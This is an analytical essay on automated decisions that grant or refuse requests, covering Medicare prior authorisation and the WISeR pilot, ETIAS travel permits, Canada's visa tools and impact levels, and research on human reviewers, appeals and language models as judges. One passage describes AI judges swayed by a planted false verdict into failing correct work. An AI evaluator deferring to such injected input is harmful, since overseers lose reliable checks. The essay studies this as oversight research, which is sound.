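Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests between 2019 and 2023, and 82% of appeals against their denials succeeded. Both figures appear in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), which summarises an article by the law and health policy professor Michelle Mello and three colleagues. According to federal data for 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denials.

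For every 1,000 requests, these rates give about 930 approvals and 70 denials. Patients or their doctors appeal eight of the denials and win seven of those appeals. The other 62 denials stand, and nobody knows how many were mistakes. The share of all denials that were wrong would be about 10% if none of those 62 were mistakes, and about 82% if people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did. It is probably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some give up because they are ill or can't understand the denial letter.

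Mello and her colleagues note that some denials result from incomplete or unclear submissions, often prepared by office staff with no clinical training. An appeal may then succeed because the doctor sends the right scan, rather than because the insurer misjudged the original request. Such a denial is still a false refusal, but a more careful reviewer might not have prevented it.

Lawyers and campaigners sometimes present an overturn rate as an error rate. The Minnesota Medical Association's brief describes a lawsuit alleging that nH Predict, an AI tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, has a "90% error rate". The brief explains that this means insurers reversed nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed.

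### The case for automating approvals

Mello and her colleagues want insurers to fully automate the approval of clearly allowable requests. Insurers approve most requests anyway, they argue, so having a person read every one mostly adds delay and stress. AI is suited to checking coverage rules and extracting basic facts from medical records. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the complex cases.

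Automating approvals could give reviewers much more time for the remaining requests. Suppose an insurer's staff spend three minutes on each of 1,000 requests, or 50 hours in all. If software approved 930 of them, the same staff could spend over 40 minutes on each of the other 70. Mello's group worries that human reviewers currently lack the time, expertise and incentives to question the AI, and this would at least give them the time. But an insurer could instead dismiss most of the staff and keep reviews at three minutes each, and none of the rules in the table would clearly prevent that.

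Germany's rule on insurance claims, which lets software decide a claim if it grants the claimant's request, rests on similar reasoning. A further argument for trusting software with health insurance approvals is that the insurer pays for any unnecessary operation it approves, whereas most of the loss fell on the account's owner when Instagram's recovery tool let a stranger in. The insurer therefore has a strong financial reason to check for false grants, even where no law requires it, and a weaker one to look for false refusals.

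### When the approval is the mistake

The insurer's financial interest does not protect patients from every bad approval. If Ruth doesn't need the injection, she takes on its risks without benefit, and nobody can undo a complication. She is unlikely to complain about the approval, because her doctor recommended the treatment and she wanted it. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, notes that prior authorisation can help patients by steering them away from unnecessary treatments, though it can also delay care they need.

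Doctors paid for each service also have a reason to order more services. KFF describes AI tools that help doctors write authorisation requests and choose billing codes that pay more. If an insurer's software approves every request that meets certain criteria, other software can learn to write requests that meet them. A dishonest clinic could use such software to request treatment for patients who don't need it or don't exist. The insurer could have clinicians check a random sample of approvals against the patients' full records. Automatically refusing more requests would not be a good answer.

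Utah is testing a narrower kind of automated grant, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions. This could benefit patients in areas with few doctors. In the pilot's current phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal. Even so, Tanner reports, in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it believes that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. Renewing a prescription can be unsafe if, for example, the software lacks a patient's latest blood test, which may show that her usual dose is no longer safe.

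Automatic approval is therefore easiest to justify for cheap, low-risk care such as a routine scan. It is harder to justify for spinal surgery or an expensive product with a history of fraud, where an insurer could reasonably have a clinician check approvals as well as denials.

### WISeR: paid from the savings

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on outpatient and doctors' services required it, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen services, including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators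 and skin substitutes for wounds.

CMS hired a technology company in each state to review the requests with tools such as AI. Doctors can treat a patient without asking first, but they face a review afterwards (Axios, *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge*, 2025). A human clinician must review every denial, so WISeR as written follows the same design as the state laws.

The way CMS pays the companies works against that safeguard. They receive a percentage of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and it earns less if it scores badly on quality. But the appeal penalty works only if patients appeal. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as those in Medicare Advantage, a company that wrongly denied 100 requests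 would face about 12 appeals, lose about 10, and keep its payment for the other 90. The quality scores would have to be strict to outweigh those payments.

CMS argues that the pilot targets services prone to fraud and waste, and cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) acknowledges that paying doctors for each service can encourage unnecessary care, but judges that the pilot has gone badly.

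Its first months were disorganised. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says they show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the records showed 5,944 denials and one wait of 83 days.

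Letters that the group published in October show CMS confronting four of the six companies. In February, Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington state, that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the guidance. Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had since fixed most of the problems.

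The delays matter because a patient who is still waiting has no refusal to appeal. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. Requiring a clinician to review denials doesn't help these patients. California's deadlines would be more useful to them, but those deadlines apply to private insurers, not traditional Medicare.

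Some evidence also suggests that the pilot reduces treatment, as CMS intended. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the first six months. Relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the drop. The effect had weakened by the second quarter.

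The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* makes clear that the study could not determine whether patients had needed the treatments they missed. The total falls by the same amount whether or not a missed injection was necessary, and Medicare saves money either way. To tell the two apart, CMS would need to have independent doctors review a sample of denied requests and to follow up with patients, including those whose doctors never sent a request.

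Congress may end the pilot before anyone does this. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to add a ban to the next one.

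## Travel permits: automatic approval that can be withdrawn

Under its European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), the EU plans to let software approve travel permits for visitors who don't need a visa, while leaving every refusal to an official. Some US laws similarly reserve medical refusals for clinicians. ETIAS officials can also withdraw a mistaken permit, sometimes before the traveller has left home. Health insurers lack this safeguard once a patient has had an operation.

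ETIAS isn't running yet. Once it launches, people from 59 countries will need a permit for short stays in 30 European countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The EU had planned to start in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. The European Commission hadn't set a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, and by October a launch in 2026 looked unlikely (Rowland, 2026, in *ETIAS*). So nobody knows yet how many applications the software will approve or how many of those approvals will be mistakes.

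### Ruth applies to visit Lisbon

Suppose Ruth lives in Leeds and wants to go to a pottery fair in Lisbon. She fills in an online form and pays €20. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the software checks that the form is complete, then compares her details with EU, Europol and Interpol databases. It looks for problems such as a stolen passport, an arrest warrant, an earlier overstay or a past refusal of entry. It also searches a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, checks her answers to background questions, and applies a set of risk rules.

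If nothing matches, the software issues the permit and emails her. No official sees the application.

A match, which the regulation calls a hit, normally goes first to a central unit of officials at Frontex, the EU's border agency. They have 12 hours to check whether the record concerns Ruth. If the arrest warrant is for another woman with the same name and there is no other hit, they delete the hit and the software issues the permit. If the record concerns Ruth, or they still doubt who she is, the application goes to a national unit in one of the participating countries.

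The national unit must decide within 96 hours of Ruth's application unless it asks her for documents or, in exceptional cases, an interview. If another country supplied the record behind the hit, that country has 60 hours to give its opinion. A country that doesn't reply in time is treated as approving, but a single negative opinion obliges the national unit to refuse.

A refusal email must name the unit responsible, the legal ground and how to appeal. Ruth would have to appeal in the country that refused her, under its national law, which is a lot of trouble for a €20 permit. Applying again may be easier, because an earlier refusal can't automatically lead to another. But it does count as a hit, so her new application wouldn't be approved automatically, even if the first refusal was a mistake.

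### Officials who have no choice

For most hits, the national unit has to assess the risk itself, and the regulation forbids it from using the risk rules to refuse anyone automatically. The application file records which staff member assessed the risk, what data the unit consulted, and the date and time of each step. Uber failed to give the Amsterdam judges this kind of evidence about its fraud team.

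The national unit must refuse an application after two kinds of hit in the Schengen Information System (SIS), a shared police and border database: a passport listed as lost, stolen or invalid, and an entry ban on the applicant. Suppose a clerk recording a stolen passport mistypes the number and enters Ruth's. The central unit would confirm that the numbers match, and the national unit would have to refuse her. Two officials would have looked at her application, but neither would have had the authority to decide differently. She would need to get the SIS record corrected, and the refusal email must explain her data protection rights.

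The risk rules could cause a subtler mistake by producing refusal rates that seem to justify them. The rules combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The EU may not base a rule solely on age or sex, or on information that reveals race or religion, but it may take account of groups with unusually high refusal rates. Suppose a rule sends everyone from one city to an official. Officials will refuse some of them, if only because they check more closely, while software approves similar people from other cities without an official's review. The first city will then have a higher refusal rate even if its residents pose no greater risk.

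The Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months, but a review based on the same refusals could miss this. Overstays are better evidence because the EU's Entry/Exit System also records the border crossings of automatically approved travellers.

### Withdrawing the permit

A permit lasts up to three years, but officials must annul it if it becomes clear that the traveller never met the conditions, and revoke it if she no longer meets them. ETIAS helps them find such cases. When a country adds an entry ban or a stolen passport to SIS, or someone adds a name to the watchlist, the software automatically compares the new entry with existing permits and sends any match to a national unit.

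The permit also doesn't entitle anyone to enter. A border guard still decides whether to admit the traveller, with her and her passport at the desk. If the national unit has doubts that don't justify a refusal, it can issue the permit with a hidden flag recommending a closer check on arrival. Two-factor authentication provided a similar second check in the Instagram takeovers.

A mistaken approval would also usually leave the EU no worse off than before ETIAS, because visitors from these countries currently travel without a permit. It could do harm if border guards treated the permit as proof that somebody had already checked the traveller.

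Withdrawal depends on new information. A dangerous person who appears in no database will pass every check, and cancelling her permit after she has crossed the border doesn't reveal where she is. A mistaken withdrawal is a false refusal. Travellers need a valid permit throughout their stay, so it could leave Ruth in Lisbon without the right to remain there. For that reason the regulation leaves the decision to a national unit and gives her the same right of appeal as after a refusal. But if the hit is a new entry ban, the official has to revoke the permit, even if the ban looks doubtful.

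### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) assesses visitor visa applicants for eligibility, which means meeting the visa's requirements, and admissibility, which concerns matters such as security and criminal records. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software can approve eligibility in routine cases, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. If the software doesn't approve eligibility, an officer assesses that too.

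IRCC introduced this system for online applications from China and India in 2018 and from all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, maintains that none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. The department has since built similar tools for other applications, including those from spouses and partners. In November 2025 it released an assessment of a tool for study permit extensions, which took an average of 162 days to process, according to Immigration News Canada.

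Canadian software can't issue a visitor visa by itself, so it has less power than ETIAS will have. Canada's electronic travel authorization, for air travellers who don't need a visa, is more like ETIAS because software makes the final approval in some cases.

IRCC notes that officers can overturn an automatic finding that a visitor is eligible, so they can correct a false grant before issuing the visa. They may not do so often, because an officer who receives a file with eligibility already settled has little reason to reopen it. The minister's briefing doesn't include the number of applications the tools approve or the number of approvals that officers reverse.

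Evidence from outside the department is also limited. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visitor visa tool in 2018, but according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, that review doesn't cover everything in the government's later rules on automated decisions.

### Applicants the software passes over

A tool that only approves can still affect the people it doesn't approve. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 deserve a visa, and the software correctly approves the eligibility of 600. The 400 applications left for officers include all 100 that should be refused, so that share rises from 10% to 25%, though the software hasn't recommended refusing anyone. An officer who notices this may read every file more suspiciously, including those of the 300 people who deserve a visa.

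IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. It takes a further precaution with a separate tool, which looks for patterns in confirmed fraud and helps select applications for extra verification: it doesn't give the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications. IRCC can't easily hide a missing eligibility approval in the same way, because the officer has to know that eligibility still needs to be assessed.

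Delay is harder to judge. IRCC argues that automation gives officers more time for complex cases, which should help everyone. But if routine applications took days instead of months and the others took as long as before, the average wait would fall without helping applicants who were not approved automatically. IRCC could settle the question by publishing separate waiting times for the two groups.

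Applicants who are refused, delayed for months or asked for more documents often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The article also describes a University of Toronto study, *Is This Not Enough?*, which compared IRCC's published assessment of the visa tool with thousands of Reddit posts in which applicants traded advice and theories. The posts show what applicants believe about the system, but they can't establish that officers treat the remaining files unfairly.

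IRCC could test its automatic approvals by withholding them from a random sample of routine applications and sending those to officers mixed in with other files. A high refusal rate in the sample would mean either that the software approves people too easily or that officers are too suspicious of files without an approval. Experienced reviewers who didn't know how each file had reached them could then determine which explanation was right.

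### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the human role in a federal decision on how severe and lasting the decision's effects are. The 2023 version has four impact levels.

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software |
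| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

The levels apply in the same way to grants and refusals, except that from Level II upwards the department must explain each refusal to the person concerned. IRCC's visitor visa tool is rated moderate, which is Level II. The directive would allow a tool with that rating to refuse people by itself, so IRCC's promise that software never refuses anyone is its own, stricter policy. If IRCC changed that policy, it would have to reassess the tool, and the rating might rise.

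A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth 169 points. Reversibility and duration fall within a group of 20 questions worth 52 points, and the type of decision is worth another eight. A system that scored the maximum on that group and on decision type, but zero elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36%. That is Level II, since Level III starts at 51%. A real system would also score points for things like using personal data, but irreversible harm alone isn't enough to require a human decision.

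Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would drop from 56% to 48%, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Some safeguards justify this, such as an appeal process that corrects mistakes quickly. Careful privacy paperwork is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a wrong decision easier to undo. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department can get a lower risk score by not finding out.

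The directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020 and to older ones they have significantly changed, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. IRCC lists no impact assessment for the electronic travel authorization because the system is older than the requirement, even though its software can make final approvals.

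The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to record each time a person overrides a system. For visitor visas, these records would show how often officers reject an automatic approval.

### Priya's visit to her mother

Suppose Priya, who lives in Delhi, applies to visit her mother in Toronto, and the software wrongly finds her eligible. An officer can overturn the finding before issuing the visa, and a border officer can still turn her away. The effects of this error are probably brief and reversible, which fits Level I or II, so the directive would let software make the decision.

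Suppose IRCC allowed the software to refuse Priya. The department rates the whole system before anyone applies, and most people who want to visit a relative can apply again after a refusal, so the tool might well stay at Level II. But if Priya's mother is dying, a visa granted two months later is useless. The harm to Priya is irreversible, yet the directive would treat her refusal like that of someone who has to postpone a holiday.

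A department could let applicants mark their cases as urgent and send those to a person, but many people would claim urgency and somebody would have to check their claims. IRCC's policy of leaving all refusals to officers is simpler and protects Priya even if she doesn't know she needs to ask, though it doesn't guarantee that the officer will decide in time.

### Border software in court

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar design in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that checks air passengers' data against databases and risk criteria. The court upheld the EU law behind it but required a person to review each match, noting that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches. It didn't require anyone to review the passengers the software hadn't flagged. ETIAS deals with travel permits under a different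 law, but the ruling would make it hard for the EU to stop having officials check hits.

Canada's Federal Court has paid less attention to software's role in refusals. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit objected to officials' use of Chinook, a program that displays applicants' information for officers. The judge found that an officer had made the decision and that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of any AI involvement. IRCC says Chinook doesn't use AI.

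This approach lets an applicant win if the officer's reasons are poor. It does little to help an applicant whose officer was more suspicious of the file because the software hadn't approved it, since the written reasons probably wouldn't mention that.

In Britain, the Home Office used a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality, though officials made the final decisions. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the campaign group Foxglove, arguing among other things that past refusals of some nationalities led to worse ratings and so to more refusals. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a judge could rule.

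## Does human review catch the mistakes?

Canada and the EU leave travel refusals to officials, and several US states leave medical refusals to clinicians, on the assumption that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that reviewers often don't, especially if they see the software's answer first. An appeal can help by giving the reviewer new information, but many people with good cases may never appeal.

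### Ben Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, including the GDPR and Canada's rules for federal agencies. It compares the role they give human overseers with research on how people use algorithms.

Human reviewers can accept a system's bad advice or reject its good advice. Police in London who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Training and explanations are the usual remedies, but people still deferred to automated systems after training, and explanations could make them trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

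Green also worries that an agency can adopt poor software because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require the agency to publish evidence that its reviewers improve decisions, and to win public approval, before it uses the software. He argues that the agency should fix or drop software that needs constant correction. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection paper, makes the related point that people often wrongly assume human operators have the authority to decide.

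Green's advice is persuasive for software that is often wrong. It helps less with rare mistakes, such as banning an account's owner after hackers had used the account. Even very good software will make some mistakes like this, and somebody has to correct them.

### Recruiters, pathologists and judges

Some later evidence supports Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

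These professionals rejected the AI's advice in 45% of cases, which might well satisfy a regulator looking for independent judgment. But they were no more likely to reject advice from the discriminatory AI than from the fair one. The imaginary clerk who reviewed Ruth's ban looked suspicious because he overrode the software only 10 times in 4,000. A clerk who overrode it 1,800 times, the same 45% rate, wouldn't necessarily be any better at finding its mistakes.

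In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong AI advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. They showed 28 trained pathology experts 20 images of tissue and asked what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. After a two-week break, the experts estimated again, this time seeing an AI's prediction. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

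The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, as the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on a request, which is too little time to form their own view.

As a precaution, reviewers could record their own answer before they see the software's. The pathology experiment didn't test this directly, and the extra step would use up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

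Reviewers may defer less to the computer when they are doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid per task and had no stake in judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. The number of studies is small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an online worker loses nothing by agreeing with the computer. A contractor with a quota of 200 appeals a day is in much the same position.

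*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. It also covers a laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. So the average reviewer's corrections may do harm even if the best reviewers' corrections help, and a platform would have to find out which of its reviewers are which.

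### A five-minute form on Reddit

Someone who hears appeals has an advantage over the people in these experiments, because the user can explain what the software missed. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) used a large online experiment to test whether different forms of appeal also make users feel more fairly treated. None of the designs improved participants' sense of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control compared with having no appeal.

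The cases in that study were hypothetical, however, and nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome, as *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out. They may have disliked losing more than they disliked the process. In workshops held after that study, described in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), users asked for representation, better communication and compassion.

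Atreja and colleagues tested appeals that could succeed, working with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. Banned users there need only send a message to appeal. For four months in 2022, a bot sent about half of the appealing users, chosen at random, to a form. On the form, they had to say what they had done, how they would behave in future and which rule they had broken, and pick out the acceptable comments from a list of five. Users who finished took a median of just under five minutes. Moderators never saw the appeals of users who didn't finish.

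| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals they granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share granted of those they saw | 11% | 32% |

The moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read and replied to a larger share of them. Users were much less likely to finish the form if their first message was abusive or resembled past appeals that had failed.

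The drop from 48 successes to 42 was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the experiment could have missed a real reduction. The data are compatible with the form preventing about five successes in every 100 appeals, when only 11 in 100 succeeded without it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people with weaker English gave up more often.

Such a form creates another problem for wrongly banned users. The moderators wanted to know whether a user had learned from the ban, so the form has a question about which rule the user broke, but Ruth didn't break one. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who finished the form wrote that they didn't know why the moderators had banned them. The researchers then added a question asking users to copy the reason from the ban message, but Jasmine Ault's message gave no specific reason.

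### Overturn rates and error rates

Users were chosen at random to receive the form, so the bans were no worse in one group than in the other. The form raised the moderators' overturn rate from 11% to 32% only by changing which appeals they saw.

On a hypothetical platform, software bans 1,000 users, 100 of them by mistake, an error rate of 10%. Forty of the wrongly banned users appeal, as do 60 users who did break the rules.

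| How the platform handles appeals | Wrongly banned users who appeal | Rightly banned users who appeal | Bans lifted | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer reads them | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| A careful reviewer reads them after a long form | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| A hurried reviewer nearly always agrees with the software | 40 | 60 | 5 | 5% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, whatever the overturn rate. Even with a careful reviewer and no form, 60 wrongly banned users lose their accounts because they never appeal. Checking a random sample drawn from all 1,000 bans would find cases like theirs.

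### One cartoon and 215 appeals

A high overturn rate sometimes reveals a fault. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, drawn to resemble the national police crest. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed it, although it broke no rules, because it matched a picture in a bank of images that human reviewers had marked as violations. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed against removals of this image and 98% had succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

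Here the 98% is good evidence about the users who didn't appeal, because the software had removed the same picture from all of them. A caption could occasionally make a difference, but there is little reason to think their posts were generally worse. A person made the original mistake by wrongly adding the cartoon to the bank, and the software repeated it. Each successful appeal restored a post without correcting the bank.

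The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images when users often appeal and often win, remove wrongly banked images within a time limit, and publish error rates for the banks. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* marks the recommendation on reassessment as "implementing in part". If Meta had automatically counted successful appeals and checked any image that reached ten, it could have found this mistake with about 200 appeals still to come.

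### Language models as judges

Language models have done well in tests of legal judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported or undermined the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not the model's, which depended more on precedent.

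The model, however, upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported it, and still did so in roughly three-quarters of runs when precedent favoured overturning it. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming. The human judges were no more likely than the model to overturn the conviction when precedent favoured doing so, but such a bias would be a serious fault in software that decides appeals from banned users.

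*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. "Correct" means the answer the experiment's designers intended. Some judges who answered differently may have used discretion the law allowed, or avoided a cap on damages that seemed unjust to a badly injured woman.

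Both tests supplied the facts, but in a ban appeal the user often disputes the facts, such as whether Athenia Rodney or a hacker posted the illegal material.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compares language models with trained reviewers on first decisions about posts, scoring both against experts' judgments. The best single models did slightly worse than one reviewer, and a majority vote of three models did nearly as well as one. Newer models may well have closed the gap, which makes Meta's claim that its tools make fewer mistakes than its staff believable. But a single reviewer is a low standard, because a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three percentage points higher than one on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms.

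A model can also defer to an earlier verdict, as people do. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges checked whether another system had moved a database correctly. They inspected the database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also received a false verdict from a supposed expert who had screened the work. It scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while a judge without the false verdict gave 0.99. Software that reads the original ban decision before the user's appeal could make the same mistake. Hiding that decision until the software has reached its own would cost much less than having employees judge every case from scratch.

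### Clorox and the help desk

Human staff also grant requests they should refuse. *Clorox's $380M Suit Says Cognizant Gave Hackers Passwords* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million over a 2023 cyberattack. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial transcripts in the complaint in which an intruder asks for password resets and staff allegedly comply without checking who is calling.

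Clorox says it had told the help desk to use a verification tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. The Record recounts a call from the lawsuit in which the caller asked for a new password for an employee's account. The help desk worker asked him to connect to Clorox's private network, and when he said he didn't have that password either, the worker agreed to reset both. Cognizant rejects the blame, saying Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed" (Carrier Management, 2025).

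If Clorox's account is right, the worker made much the same mistake as Instagram's recovery system in 2026, granting a reset without evidence of who was asking. Replacing that system with employees would have protected Instagram's users only if the employees had reliably made the check that the software missed. An employee may become suspicious of a caller who has lost every password at once, and a thief has to fool employees one call at a time, whereas a single bug exposed thousands of Instagram accounts in six weeks. But an employee can also skip a step because the caller sounds stressed or the queue is long, which ordinary code doesn't do.

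Clorox's backup procedure was weak even as written, because an attacker can often find a manager's name on LinkedIn. A safer system would let the help desk worker investigate but block the reset until MyID confirms the caller's identity or the manager approves the reset through a separate channel. An honest employee locked out at midnight might then have to wait until the manager wakes up.

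## Which direction of error should a person review?

Reviewers miss many mistakes and their time costs money, so an organisation has to choose which decisions they check. The systems and laws in this table differ in which decisions a person reviews.

| Case | Who grants | Who refuses | Who hears appeals | Who bears each mistake | What someone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's recovery chat, spring 2026 | Software | Software | Unclear | The owner bears both | The takeover, but not the exposure of messages |
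| Meta's account bans | Software or staff leave an account up | Mostly software | People, according to Meta | False grant: targets of abuse and scams. False refusal: the user | The ban, until Meta deletes the account |
| DSA, Article 20 | Software may | Software may | The platform, with a disputed duty to involve staff | As for Meta's bans | The decision, if the platform still has the content |
| DSA, Article 21 | The platform | The platform | An independent body that can't bind the platform | As for Meta's bans | Whatever the platform agrees to reverse |
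| GDPR, Article 22 | Software, under an exception | Software, under an exception | Usually a person, on request | False grant: the organisation or a third party. False refusal: the applicant | A refused loan, but not always the purchase that depended on it |
| California's health insurance law | Most likely software | A clinician | The insurer first | False grant: the insurer and sometimes the patient. False refusal: the patient | An unpaid bill, but not an operation |
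| ETIAS, not yet running | Software, if it finds no match | An official | The refusing country | False grant: the public. False refusal: the traveller | The permit, but not a missed visit |
| Canada's visitor visas | Software settles eligibility and an officer issues the visa | An officer | A court can review the refusal | As for ETIAS | The visa, but not a missed visit |

In every row, a false refusal harms the person refused, while a false grant can harm almost anyone.

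In the California, ETIAS and Canadian cases, only people may refuse, and the organisation either pays for a bad approval itself or has another chance to catch the mistake. By contrast, when Meta's recovery chat let a stranger into an account, Meta bore little of the loss, and it had no later check on accounts without two-factor authentication.

### Review the refusals

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, defend letting software grant benefits but not refuse them. Their main example is US disability benefits. Of about 1.04 million people who applied in 1998, the Social Security Administration approved 36% at first and 59% in the end. So more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due, some of them for years, and applicants sometimes die before they get an answer.

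The agency already uses text-matching software to find applications that name certain grave diseases, such as the brain cancer glioblastoma, and processes those applications faster. Pasquale and Malgieri would accept a more ambitious system that awarded benefits whenever an application closely resembled past successful ones, even if nobody could explain the score. They would not accept such a system for refusals, because people need to know the real reasons for a refusal before they can contest it.

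They admit that such software would sometimes pay the wrong people, for example someone who is gravely ill but still has a well-paid job. They think the cost to the public would be negligible if these awards stayed a small share of the total, and they would rely on regular audits to find mistakes. In a footnote, they add that an award with harmful side effects may not be wholly positive, in which case the software shouldn't make it. That condition would rule out giving Ruth's account to a stranger.

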